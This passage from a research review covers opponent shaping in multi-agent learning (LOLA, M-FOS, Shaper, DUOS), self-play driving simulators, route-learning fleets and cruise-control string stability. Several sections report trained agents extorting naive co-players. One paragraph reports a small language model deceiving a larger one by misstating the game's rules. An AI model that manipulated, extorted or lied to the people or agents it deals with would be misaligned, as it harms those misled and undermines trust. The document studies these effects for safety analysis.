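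LOLA's need for the other agent's parameters would be a serious obstacle between rival companies. A LOLA agent can instead estimate the other's policy from its behaviour, but it then cooperates less reliably. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents of different colours move around a small grid picking up coins in those colours. An agent gains one point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

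A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but much more in chicken. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, used a version of chicken in which an agent that goes straight while the other swerves takes one point from it, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. Two naive learners averaged about zero, while two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, which means that they crashed in roughly 86% of rounds. After a single update, a LOLA agent usually goes straight, which would teach a naive learner to swerve, but here both were LOLA agents and kept going straight.

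A merge can be a game of chicken, so this result is more relevant to traffic than the better-known result about tit-for-tat, and it suggests the opposite conclusion.

The obvious way to correct LOLA's false assumption about the other agent is for each agent to model the other as a LOLA agent, then as an agent that models LOLA agents, and so on. Willi and colleagues show that this process doesn't always converge, even in simple games. They then trained neural networks to produce pairs of updates in which each agent correctly anticipates the other. These agents generally reached good joint outcomes, including a nearly optimal total payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although they did not learn tit-for-tat. LOLA can also push agents away from stable outcomes where ordinary learning would stay. Researchers had blamed this on the false assumption, but Willi and colleagues proved that correcting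 the assumption does not solve the problem.

### Learning how to shape

Lu and colleagues dropped the formula and had the agent learn by trial and error how to shape the other agent's learning. Their method, M-FOS, treats each episode as one move in a larger game, whose state is both agents' current policies. On each move, the agent chooses a policy for the next episode, and its reward is what it earns in that episode. The other agent learns after every episode. Standard reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm searches for the way of choosing policies that earns the most over 100 episodes. M-FOS needs no model of how the other agent learns, because the effects of the agent's choices on that learning show up in its rewards in later episodes.

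In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. An agent that always defects is sure of at least −2, so the naive learner would have done better by defecting in every round. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between defecting and an extortionate policy, under which the other agent does best by cooperating but M-FOS keeps most of the gain. The naive learner changed its policy in small steps, so it was always adjusting to a policy that M-FOS was about to abandon.

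M-FOS also exploited LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. In chicken, it won when it could choose its opening policy, but lost when it had to start from a random one, because LOLA was the first to commit to going straight. Two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, averaging −1.01, but only after training that began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

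Khan and colleagues simplified M-FOS into Shaper, a single network with a memory. Shaper plays a trial, which is a series of episodes with the same co-player (the other agent), and clears its memory only at the end. The co-player keeps learning during the trial. Shaper uses its memory to track how the co-player behaves within an episode and how that behaviour changes across episodes. In one test the co-player stopped learning after two episodes, and Shaper switched to exploiting the co-player's frozen policy. A version without memory across episodes failed to do this.

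Shaper's own weights were fixed during these tests, and it adapted only through its memory. Driving software that is frozen between releases could therefore still shape other road users if it kept a memory of earlier encounters with them.

### Who gains

Khan and colleagues' main test was a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which agents can see only part of the grid. The agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and one can then fire a beam at the other to trigger a round of the game. Each agent's coins set its odds of cooperating, so an agent with one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates with probability 25%. The table compares the pair of Shaper and a naive co-player with a pair of naive learners that trained together. The figures for the repeated dilemma are averages per round over 20 co-players, and the others are averages per episode over 100 random seeds.

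| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, co-player | Total without Shaper | Total with Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world dilemma | 5.6, 5.6 | 22.4, 21.5 | 11.1 | 43.9 |
| Coin Game | 0.5, 0.3 | 4.6, −3.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Repeated dilemma | −2.0, −2.0 | −0.1, −2.8 | −4.0 | −2.9 |

The grid-world result best supports the hope that shaping is prosocial. Both agents earned about four times as much as naive learners do. Shaper achieved this by collecting almost all the coins early in the trial, especially the defect coins, which left the co-player mostly cooperate coins to pick up. The co-player then earned rewards while holding cooperate coins and learned to keep collecting them.

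In the other two games, the co-player scored much lower than it would have with another naive learner, although the total score still rose. Khan and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that shaping in grid worlds "tends to find more prosocial solutions" than naive learning. This is true of the total score in every row of the table. But Shaper was rewarded only for its own score, and whether the co-player also gained depended on the game. In traffic, average travel times could similarly fall because one fleet had taught everyone else to give way to it.

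Khan and colleagues caution against reading too much into the Coin Game figures. A practised agent can grab every coin before a beginner reaches it, so the beginner learns nothing. The positions on the grid also often reveal what an agent has just done, so even a method without memory did as well as Shaper. But practice alone doesn't explain Shaper's results, because when they replaced Shaper with a fully trained naive learner, that learner earned only 0.7 and its co-player −0.3.

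The naive learner has also lost more as the methods have improved. In the repeated dilemma, it averaged −1.54 against LOLA, −2.14 against M-FOS and −2.8 against Shaper. The set-ups differ somewhat, but shapers seem to have become better at exploiting naive learners by looking further ahead.

### Shapers that meet other shapers

A naive learner is an easy opponent. When Khan and colleagues paired their trained agents with one another in the grid-world dilemma, two Shapers earned about 16.5 each and two M-FOS agents about 16.3. But when a Shaper played an M-FOS agent, the Shaper earned 7.3 and the M-FOS agent 5.1, close to what naive learners get. Two agents trained with the method without memory earned nothing against each other, though such an agent had earned 16.2 against a naive learner.

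Lee and colleagues ran a larger tournament in November 2026, and their version of chicken gave the clearest result. Both agents get 3 points if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Shaper and M-FOS each scored about 3.9 a round against a naive learner, which learned to swerve. Against each other they scored 0.26 and 0.06. Every outcome except a crash gives the pair at least 5 points in total, so they must have crashed in about 94% of rounds, and either one could have scored at least 1 by always swerving. Of the seven entrants, the naive learner came second, Shaper fifth and M-FOS last. Lee and colleagues suggest that Shaper and M-FOS had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners.

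Lee and colleagues trained their own method, DUOS, against more varied opponents. It played 40% of its training games against copies of itself, 40% against naive learners and the rest against agents that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect. In the repeated dilemma it still exploited naive learners, which ended up cooperating in 93% of rounds while DUOS cooperated in 16%. Copies of DUOS, however, cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, and DUOS agents from separate training runs cooperated in much the same way. To check that DUOS was steering the naive learner, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match onward. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time. DUOS did not solve chicken, where a version trained only on the prisoner's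 dilemma refused to yield to Shaper or M-FOS and mostly crashed.

These experiments all have two players. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to groups of three, four and five. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game, in which one player's shovelling clears the road for everyone, and two games in which cooperation pays only if enough players join in. A single Shaper among naive learners often raised the group's total, but its advantage shrank in larger groups. It had most trouble in the games that need many cooperators. The difficulty of a game could also change with group size. One of those games needs three cooperators whether there are four players or five, so players who choose at random succeed 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five.

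The effect of adding more Shapers depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group's total payoff was highest when about a third of its members were Shapers. A majority of Shapers exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell. In the snowdrift game, more Shapers raised the total because they coordinated on which naive learner would do the shovelling. In the games that need many cooperators, extra Shapers generally didn't help. Souly and colleagues trained the Shapers in each group together, an advantage that cars from rival companies would not have.

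### Language models as players

Two recent studies used language models in place of small networks built for one game. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2, a small Google model with two billion parameters. Each agent read a description of the game and the result of the last round, then replied with a single token for its move. The naive agent learned after every 20-round episode, while the shaper learned only after each trial of five episodes. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each outcome.

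Two naive agents ended up defecting in the repeated dilemma and earned 1.00 each. The shaper earned 3.96, close to the most the game allows, and held its opponent to 0.10. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In matching pennies, it won 0.99 a round. In chicken, it earned 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01 by going straight until the opponent gave way. These results barely changed when Garcia Segura and colleagues varied how cooperative the opponent was at the start. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce the same effect.

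The same method could help both agents. In stag hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating but each can safely hunt alone, pairs of naive agents usually played safe and earned 1.30 each, while a shaper and its opponent earned 3.96 each. In another experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The shaper then taught an opponent with ordinary payoffs to cooperate, and the opponent earned 2.86 instead of 1.00. The effect on the other agent therefore depended heavily on what the designers rewarded.

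Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models in three games using standard reinforcement learning without shaping. All of the models became greedy, including those that had been fairly cooperative at first. In one game, two agents divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other, and they can talk before they propose a split. The trained agents told the truth about what the coins were worth to them but then claimed all the coins.

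A further experiment by Piche and colleagues is closer to the position of a robotaxi company between releases, when its fleet's software is fixed. They froze a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, at a low reasoning setting and trained a small model against it. The small model learned to exploit the larger one, partly by misstating the rules. In this game, a hand of rock, paper or scissors decides which player values the coins more. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock, and the larger model accepted this. Anyone who learns, including human drivers, could similarly learn to exploit a fleet whose software stays the same.

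Piche and colleagues found a partial remedy in Advantage Alignment, a method based on LOLA that needs little enough compute to use with language models. It adds a term to the update that favours actions good for the other agent when the learning agent has been doing well lately, and discourages them when it has been doing badly. Most of the resulting agents cooperated with one another and retaliated against greedy ones. When Piche and colleagues stopped these agents from learning and trained a new agent against them, the new agent learned to cooperate. But two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs with a different family of model failed. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the original Advantage Alignment result in the repeated dilemma, though no code for it was available, and failed in all six attempts.

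### Cooperation without a special learning rule

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found that agents can learn to cooperate without any shaping mechanism (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). The agents relied on in-context learning, in which a network with fixed weights adapts to what it has observed so far. In training, each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against opponents with fixed, randomly chosen policies, without being told which kind it faced. The agents ended up cooperating with one another under two different learning algorithms.

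Weis and colleagues studied the steps of this process separately to see why. Agents that trained only against the random opponents learned to work out an opponent's policy within a game and switch to the best reply. That made them exploitable, and new agents that trained against them learned to extort them. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first by changing its behaviour within a game and then by changing what it learned in its weights. Training against a mixture of opponents combines all these pressures.

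Without the random opponents, the agents learned to defect. They also defected if they were given a label identifying the other learner, or were given a fixed opponent's exact policy, so that they didn't have to infer how their opponent would play. This matters for traffic because robotaxis are easy to recognise. Although companies already train their cars against varied traffic, the cars could still learn to treat a rival's cars as a separate category.

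All of this evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues also took their explanation from earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues, which used a different training method. Lee and colleagues rebuilt that method, and their version passed one check but did not reproduce the result for mixed groups of opponents.

### From games to cars

None of these agents drives, and the games make shaping easier than it would be on a road. A shaper in a game faces the same learner repeatedly, while two cars that meet at a merge may never meet again. Two companies, or a company and a city's drivers, are closer to the games because they do keep meeting. But M-FOS shapes its opponent over 100 updates, and a company that retrained once a month would take more than eight years to make that many. Drivers could adapt much faster. The shaper also needs a great deal of practice. Lee and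 colleagues trained a cooperative version of M-FOS on about 2.8 million simulated series of matches.

Crashes also happen more easily in these games than on real roads. In chicken, both agents choose at the same moment and can't revise their choice, whereas a driver who sees that the other car isn't slowing can still brake. At a real merge, two cars that are both slow to yield would more often end up braking hard or in a standoff than colliding.

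Shaper and DUOS depend less on inside information than LOLA did because, once trained, they work from what they observe in play. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets the other agent's beliefs instead of its policy parameters. This method improved behaviour in some simple games but was sensitive to technical settings in richer games with hidden roles.

A company could also train a shaper without meaning to, because M-FOS is ordinary reinforcement learning with a long horizon and an opponent that learns. Today's simulators leave out motorists who get used to robotaxis over months, and adding them would make testing more realistic. But if a company also trained its driving policy in a simulator that included them, and rewarded quick trips over many simulated months, the policy could learn to drive in ways that get motorists used to giving way.

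The tournament results also show that testing is harder than it first appeared. The original objection was that developers test a car in traffic that doesn't learn. But Shaper and M-FOS had both trained against learning opponents, and both did very well against them in chicken. Only a match between the two revealed that they would crash. Rival companies that keep their software secret have no easy way to run such a match before their cars meet on the road.

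## Simulated traffic: cars that learn to drive and to choose routes together

Simulators let learning agents interact in conditions closer to real traffic than games like chicken or the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have used them to study both driving and route choice. In the driving studies, cars steer and brake several times a second and have to get past one another at junctions and merges. In the route-choice studies, each car picks a route once a day, as in the two-road model, but usually on the street map of a real town.

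### Learning to drive among copies

Self-play means training an agent in simulation against copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used it at Apple to teach a policy to drive without recordings of human drivers (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, repeats the following cycle.

1. Gigaflow places up to 150 agents at random on a map and gives each one a destination and a set of reward weights.
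2. One neural network chooses the next action for every agent, using only what that agent can observe, such as the nearby road, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 other road users.
3. The simulator moves all the agents forward by 0.3 seconds and works out each one's reward.
4. After many such steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely.
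5. Every agent switches to the adjusted network, and the cycle starts again.

Let J(θ, θ′) be the reward that an agent with policy θ can expect among agents with policy θ′. Each round of self-play is then roughly

new θ = θ + δ · ∇₁J(θ, θ),

where ∇₁ means that only the first θ varies. This is the naive learner's update, but afterwards all the partners change in the same way, so they are always exactly as skilled as the learner. *TerraZero* (2026), a later self-play system, counts this as an advantage, because the traffic gets harder as the policy improves and nobody has to design the lessons.

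Gigaflow's reward has nine terms. Agents gain reward for reaching their destination, keeping to their lane and making progress, and lose it for colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, reversing, running red lights and taking time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew the weights at random for each agent, so some agents drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No agent could see another's weights or destination. Up to 5% of agents occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. The policy therefore trained among more varied drivers than if every agent had been an identical copy.

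The simulator ran 38,400 such worlds at once on eight graphics processors. A full training run took less than ten days and covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. The cars learned some skills late. In one test, an accident forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 3 million km of training, cars in the far lane sometimes managed to merge, and after 90 million km every car got through reliably.

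The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three public driving benchmarks, although researchers had built those systems for these benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, which is based on traffic recorded by Waymo's cars, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that the policy could have avoided five. The benchmark's simulated drivers caused over half, sometimes by swerving straight into the car, and most of the others occurred in scenes that began with road users already overlapping.

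The policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents. The paper compares this with American drivers, who average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But in this test every other road user was running the same policy, with its weights set to put safety first. The test also had less random disturbance than training, and none of the cars had to interpret camera images. The result is good evidence that a large population of copies can share roads safely, which wasn't obvious beforehand, but much weaker evidence that a copy would be safe among road users that don't run the policy.

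Newer systems relax some of Gigaflow's simplifications. *TerraZero* criticises Gigaflow for using synthetic maps and agents that all move in the same way. In *SHRED* (2026), cars, pedestrians and cyclists learn together, each type with its own physics and rewards. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play, in which one policy controlled a car and up to ten of its neighbours, with training a single learning car among other simulated traffic. Self-play showed no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates, so training alongside copies may not be essential. PlusAI (2026), a self-driving truck company, says that it uses self-play to rehearse difficult encounters and that a separate safety layer screens the resulting plans.

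### Habits that fail with strangers

A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and self-play gives an agent no reason to pick the one that strangers use. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow street. They get past if both move to their own right or both to their own left, and otherwise they block each other. Let p be the probability that the first car goes right and q the probability that the second does. If getting past is worth 1, then

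J(p, q) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and J rises with p at the rate 2q − 1. In self-play q equals p. If p happens to start a little above ½, it climbs to 1, and if it starts a little below, it falls to 0. Now suppose two companies train separately and each starts at random. Half the time they end up on opposite sides. Each company's cars then pass one another perfectly in its own tests, and the first meeting between the two fleets fails every time.

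*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had already seen this kind of failure in the card game Hanabi, the board game Diplomacy and simplified traffic games. The paper points out that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as long as its partners have learned to expect that.

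*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed Gigaflow's general approach to train a driving policy on a street map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to put it in a real car. They staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car waiting to join from a side road, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. None collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road gave way, the reverse of what traffic law requires. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 meetings. The copies of the policy reliably settled who went first, but they hardly relied on the road markings to do so.

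This behavior arose because the reward had no term for giving way at stop lines, but it would still surprise a human driver on the main road. The policy also had trouble with unfamiliar drivers. On the CARLA benchmark, where the other cars follow fixed rules, it sometimes pulled out to overtake despite oncoming traffic. Both cars braked in time but then stayed stuck facing each other, because neither would give way. Sisask and colleagues concluded that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

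Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The comparison is uneven, because their networks were a tenth of the size and had never trained on CARLA's maps, whereas Gigaflow had trained on variants of them. Some of the gap also came from a loophole in the simulator, which penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected, the policy had driven around the line through the oncoming lane.

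### A little human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of human data that would pull self-play towards human conventions. They kept the reward minimal, with +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. First they trained a second network, the anchor, to imitate a sample of human driving. Then they ran self-play for about 63 simulated years with an extra penalty:

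loss = ordinary self-play loss + λ · KL(anchor, policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the actions that the anchor and the policy would take in the same situation, and λ sets how much the difference matters.

The narrow street shows why a small penalty can have a large effect. Suppose the anchor goes right with probability 0.95. The push on p is then

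(2p − 1) + λ(0.95 − p)/[p(1 − p)].

For small λ, two stable conventions remain. Once λ exceeds about 0.134, the expression is positive for every p below ½, so the left-hand convention disappears and every starting point leads to the right-hand one. At that strength, the policy settles on choosing right about 99% of the time, more consistently than the anchor it was imitating. Human data only has to determine which convention the policy adopts, because self-play then makes the policy follow it consistently.

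Cornelisse and colleagues tested each driving policy in 10,000 nine-second scenes, first among copies of itself and then among vehicles that replayed recorded human driving.

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions with recorded traffic | At-fault collisions with recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
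| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. With three hours, the share of at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 mph fell from 23% under plain self-play to 2%. The anchored policies also kept more distance and cut in less. However, the 30-minute version left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%. An at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes is still about one for every 20 minutes of driving in such scenes, so none of these policies is close to ready for real streets.

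The imitation model in the third row had learned from far more human driving than the others, yet it collided most often when driving among copies of itself. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest this is partly because it had never trained with partners that react. Each policy tended to do well in the kind of traffic it had trained in. They also trained policies directly against the recordings. These did best of all in recorded traffic, with at-fault collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes, but their collision rate rose to 0.8–1.2% among their own copies.

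*SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach but anchors self-play to a large model of human driving. This helps cars drive among people, and it may help them drive among other companies' cars if those also stay close to human habits. But two companies' cars could each depart slightly from those habits in ways that are incompatible. Testing for this would require running both companies' policies in the same simulator.

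### Training with varied rivals

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with racing drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four drone policies side by side, each with its own network, and the four learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by following complementary lines around the track. But when each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed on average only about 60% of the race before crashing or finishing. Each policy had learned to fit around three particular partners, so its copies tried to fly through the same space.

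The drones failed with copies of themselves because their policy had adapted to the different partners they trained with. A car company faces the same problem in reverse, since a car trained by self-play adapts to copies of itself and may fail with others.

Geles and colleagues addressed this by varying the opponents. In their league training, a policy raced earlier versions of itself 75% of the time and opponents from a pool of 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. Some policies in the pool had learned to fly fast without responding to other racers. In 64,000 simulated races between policies from several training methods, the league policies completed more of the race than any other kind. They averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, only 0.03 seconds slower than policies trained to fly alone. Averaged over races with one to eight copies, they crashed 23% of the time, compared with 78% for the policies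 trained alone.

The advantage held up outside the simulator. When four league-trained drones raced each other on a real track, they completed 91% of the distance on average. Three of them also raced a five-time Swiss champion without hitting him, although he often crashed on his own.

This result carries over to cars only partly. The opponents in the simulated races were mostly new individuals of the same kinds that had been in the league. When eight copies raced together, twice as many drones as in training, completion fell to 56%. Racing drones also don't have to obey traffic law, and they can crash at a rate that no car company could accept. But the result agrees with the experiments in simple games, where agents that had trained only against naive learners did worst when they met each other. If a company wanted to prepare for a rival's cars but didn't have the rival's software, a varied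 league would be a reasonable substitute.

### Fleets that learn which way to go

Most of the recent evidence on fleets that learn their routes comes from Rafał Kucharski's group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The group uses SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each vehicle individually, so congestion arises from queues and junctions instead of from a formula. In these studies, simulated human drivers commute every day until their route choices settle. Some of them then switch to cars that choose routes by reinforcement learning, and the researchers compare travel times before and after the switch.

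The smallest study, *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), simulated 22 drivers with two routes. Cars on the shorter route must give way to cars on the longer one where the two meet. This creates two equilibria, one where everyone takes the shorter route and the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds, and one where everyone takes the longer route and it lasts 65.9 seconds.

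When one driver became a learner, every algorithm tested found the best route quickly without affecting other drivers. When ten drivers became learners at once, each rewarded for keeping its own trip short, five of the seven algorithms had still not settled after 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years. Those five started from the better equilibrium and ended with average trips of 67.0 to 71.8 seconds, 26–35% longer than before. The other two, which belong to the same family as Gigaflow's algorithm, settled at 54.0 and 57.4 seconds, much closer to the original time. Some algorithms had problems with as few as four learners.

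So a test with a single learning car would have found nothing wrong with any of the seven, just as in the two-road model. But the results also depend heavily on the choice of algorithm. The researchers designed the network to have a good and a bad equilibrium, and a company that saw its cars still choosing almost at random after a few months would presumably try a different method.

### Larger networks and other rewards

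*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,200 drivers on the street map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with three routes for each journey. Learning cars then replaced a third of the drivers. Each car's reward was a weighted mix of four travel times: its own and the averages for learning cars, human drivers, and everyone. Different weights produced six kinds of fleet, from altruistic, rewarded only for reducing everyone's average, to malicious, rewarded only for increasing the human drivers' average.

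The learners shortened their trips by up to 5%. Whenever the reward gave weight to a car's own travel time, the learners ended up faster than the human drivers. The effect on the human drivers depended on the reward, as did the effect on the other agent in the opponent-shaping experiments.

Success is harder on a wider range of maps. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from 29 real road networks, 28 of them around Paris, and tested four leading algorithms on it. Despite long and costly training, the algorithms "rarely outperformed humans". That makes the danger less immediate, because a company has little reason to install a route learner that rarely does better than the drivers it replaces.

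The most detailed figures come from *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt and 523 in the French town of Provins. In the main Ingolstadt experiment, 40% of the vehicles became learners after 300 days and trained for another 10,000 days. The researchers then froze the learned policies and measured trips over 100 days.

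With a purely selfish reward, the learners' trips became 3.7% shorter and the human drivers' trips 1.7% longer. The average trip time over all vehicles fell by 0.5%, so traffic as a whole would look slightly better. Human drivers would lose about 20 seconds on a 20-minute trip, which few would notice, but nearly all of them would be delayed every day.

The researchers then charged each learner for the delay it caused. Car i's reward became

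rᵢ = −eᵢ − βmᵢ,

where eᵢ is its own travel time, mᵢ is the total time it adds to everyone else's trips, and β sets the weight of that delay. To find mᵢ, they ran each day again without car i, keeping the other cars' routes the same, and compared the results. In the table, a minus sign means a shorter trip than before the learners arrived.

| Reward in Ingolstadt | Human drivers | Learning cars | All vehicles |
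|---|---|---|---|
| Own time only | +1.7% | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| Own time and delay to others, β = 0.1 | +1.1% | −3.8% | −0.9% |

A small social term therefore helped everybody, including the learners as a group. It did not remove the harm to human drivers.

In the simulations, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the overall improvement in Ingolstadt from 0.9% to about 0.4%, and higher values made things worse. In Provins, too, β = 1 was too much. In theory, a larger weight should work better. Adding eᵢ and mᵢ gives everyone's total travel time minus the total without car i, and car i's choice of route can't change the total without it. So at β = 1, any change of route that improves a car's reward also cuts everyone's total travel time by the same amount. The learning fell short even though each car's incentives matched the city's. One likely reason is noise, since mᵢ adds up small changes in hundreds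 of other trips and each learner has to work out from this sum which route was better.

Computing the social term also takes more than 4 million extra simulations. To reduce this, Psarou and colleagues tried applying the term to only the 10% of learners whose choices affected traffic the most. Those cars' trips became 0.2% longer than before they started learning, while the other learners' trips became 4.2% shorter. A passenger in one of those cars would have good reason to want a different one, and a company whose cars used the social term while a rival's did not would be at a similar disadvantage.

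### How the other drivers are modelled

Simulation allows controlled comparisons that are impossible on real roads, such as rerunning the same morning's traffic in Ingolstadt with one car missing, or hiding the stop lines from a driver to see whether they matter. It can also prove that something is possible, such as learners that each do well alone but fail together. It is harder to tell from simulation how often this would happen on real roads, because the result depends on how the simulator models other road users.

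Much of this work relies on the same model of a human driver. SUMO, Waymax and nuPlan, another of Gigaflow's benchmarks, all use versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration to

a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²].

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, s the gap to the car in front, and s\* the gap its driver would like. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes as the gap closes. The formula describes following another car quite well, but it leaves out how drivers guess what a robotaxi will do, get impatient with one or get used to it.

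Recorded traffic comes from real people but, as Waymo points out, doesn't react to the test car. A recorded driver can therefore rear-end the test car, so Cornelisse and colleagues counted at-fault collisions separately. They also say they don't know how well their results would carry over to real roads.

The route studies need a model of how people learn, and they use a simple one. A simulated driver in Csömör keeps an expected travel time for each route. After each trip it updates the expectation for the route it took,

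new expectation = (1 − α) · old expectation + α · latest time,

and it usually picks a route with a low expectation. That is also a naive learner. In Ingolstadt, the researchers switched even this off once the learning cars arrived, so the drivers who lost 1.7% never looked for a better way to work. They might have won some of it back, or they might have unsettled the fleet.

The study with 22 drivers hints that this could matter. When Psarou, Akman and colleagues let human drivers switch routes with 10% probability, the only two algorithms that had succeeded still settled, but at the worse equilibrium. Average trips rose from 53.1 seconds to 70.1 and 72.3 seconds. Random switching is a crude stand-in for human adaptation, though, and real drivers would have more reason to switch back.

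Psarou and colleagues argue from this that today's simulators are not good enough to train route-learning fleets. Real people change their departure times, stay at home and have accidents, and a real network can have 10⁴⁰ possible routes, while the simulation had two. The fleet would then have to do some of its learning on real streets, where it can learn only once per commute. In the simulations, the two algorithms that settled took about 1,000 days when they started from the worse equilibrium, and much longer when they started from the better one.

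## Trials with real cars: how disturbances grow or fade along a line of traffic

Cars can affect one another badly even if they don't learn. Adaptive cruise control, now common on new cars, holds a chosen speed on an open road and a chosen gap behind a slower car. Each car reacts to the one in front, and the car behind must then respond to that reaction. Because the software is fixed, researchers can study these interactions on real roads without waiting for cars that learn.

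### The gain from one car to the next

Suppose the first car in a line briefly slows by 5 km/h. The next car slows as well, perhaps by a little more or a little less. The size of its dip divided by the size of the first is the gain, g. If all the cars respond alike, the dip after n more cars is

5 · gⁿ km/h.

If each car enlarges the dip by 20%, g is 1.2 and the dip is about 21 km/h after eight cars. If each car shrinks it by 20%, the dip is less than 1 km/h after eight cars. A line is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass back along it, and string unstable if some of them grow.

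The gain depends on how the car is set up. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, modelled a car on cruise control as

acceleration = k₁(s − s₀ − Tv) + k₂(v₁ − v).

Here s is the gap to the car in front, s₀ the gap the car would leave at a standstill, v its own speed and v₁ the speed of the car in front. T is the time gap, the number of seconds of driving the car tries to keep between itself and the next. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it corrects its gap and matches the other car's speed. If the speed of the car in front oscillates at ω radians per second, solving the equation gives

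g² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²].

Multiplying this out shows that g is never above 1, whatever ω is, exactly when

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

So a longer time gap helps, and so does a firmer response. Any delay in the sensors makes the condition harder to meet.

Following a car that holds a steady speed is much easier than damping oscillations. In this model, the follower settles at the right gap as long as k₁ and k₂ are positive, but it can still amplify every slow oscillation that reaches it.

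### Cruise control in a line

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove set patterns, such as switching between 55 and 49 mph, and the test car followed using adaptive cruise control. From more than 1,200 miles of driving, the researchers found the values of k₁, k₂, T and the sensor delay that best reproduced each car's behaviour. All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition above is between 0.3 and 0.9, well below the required 2.

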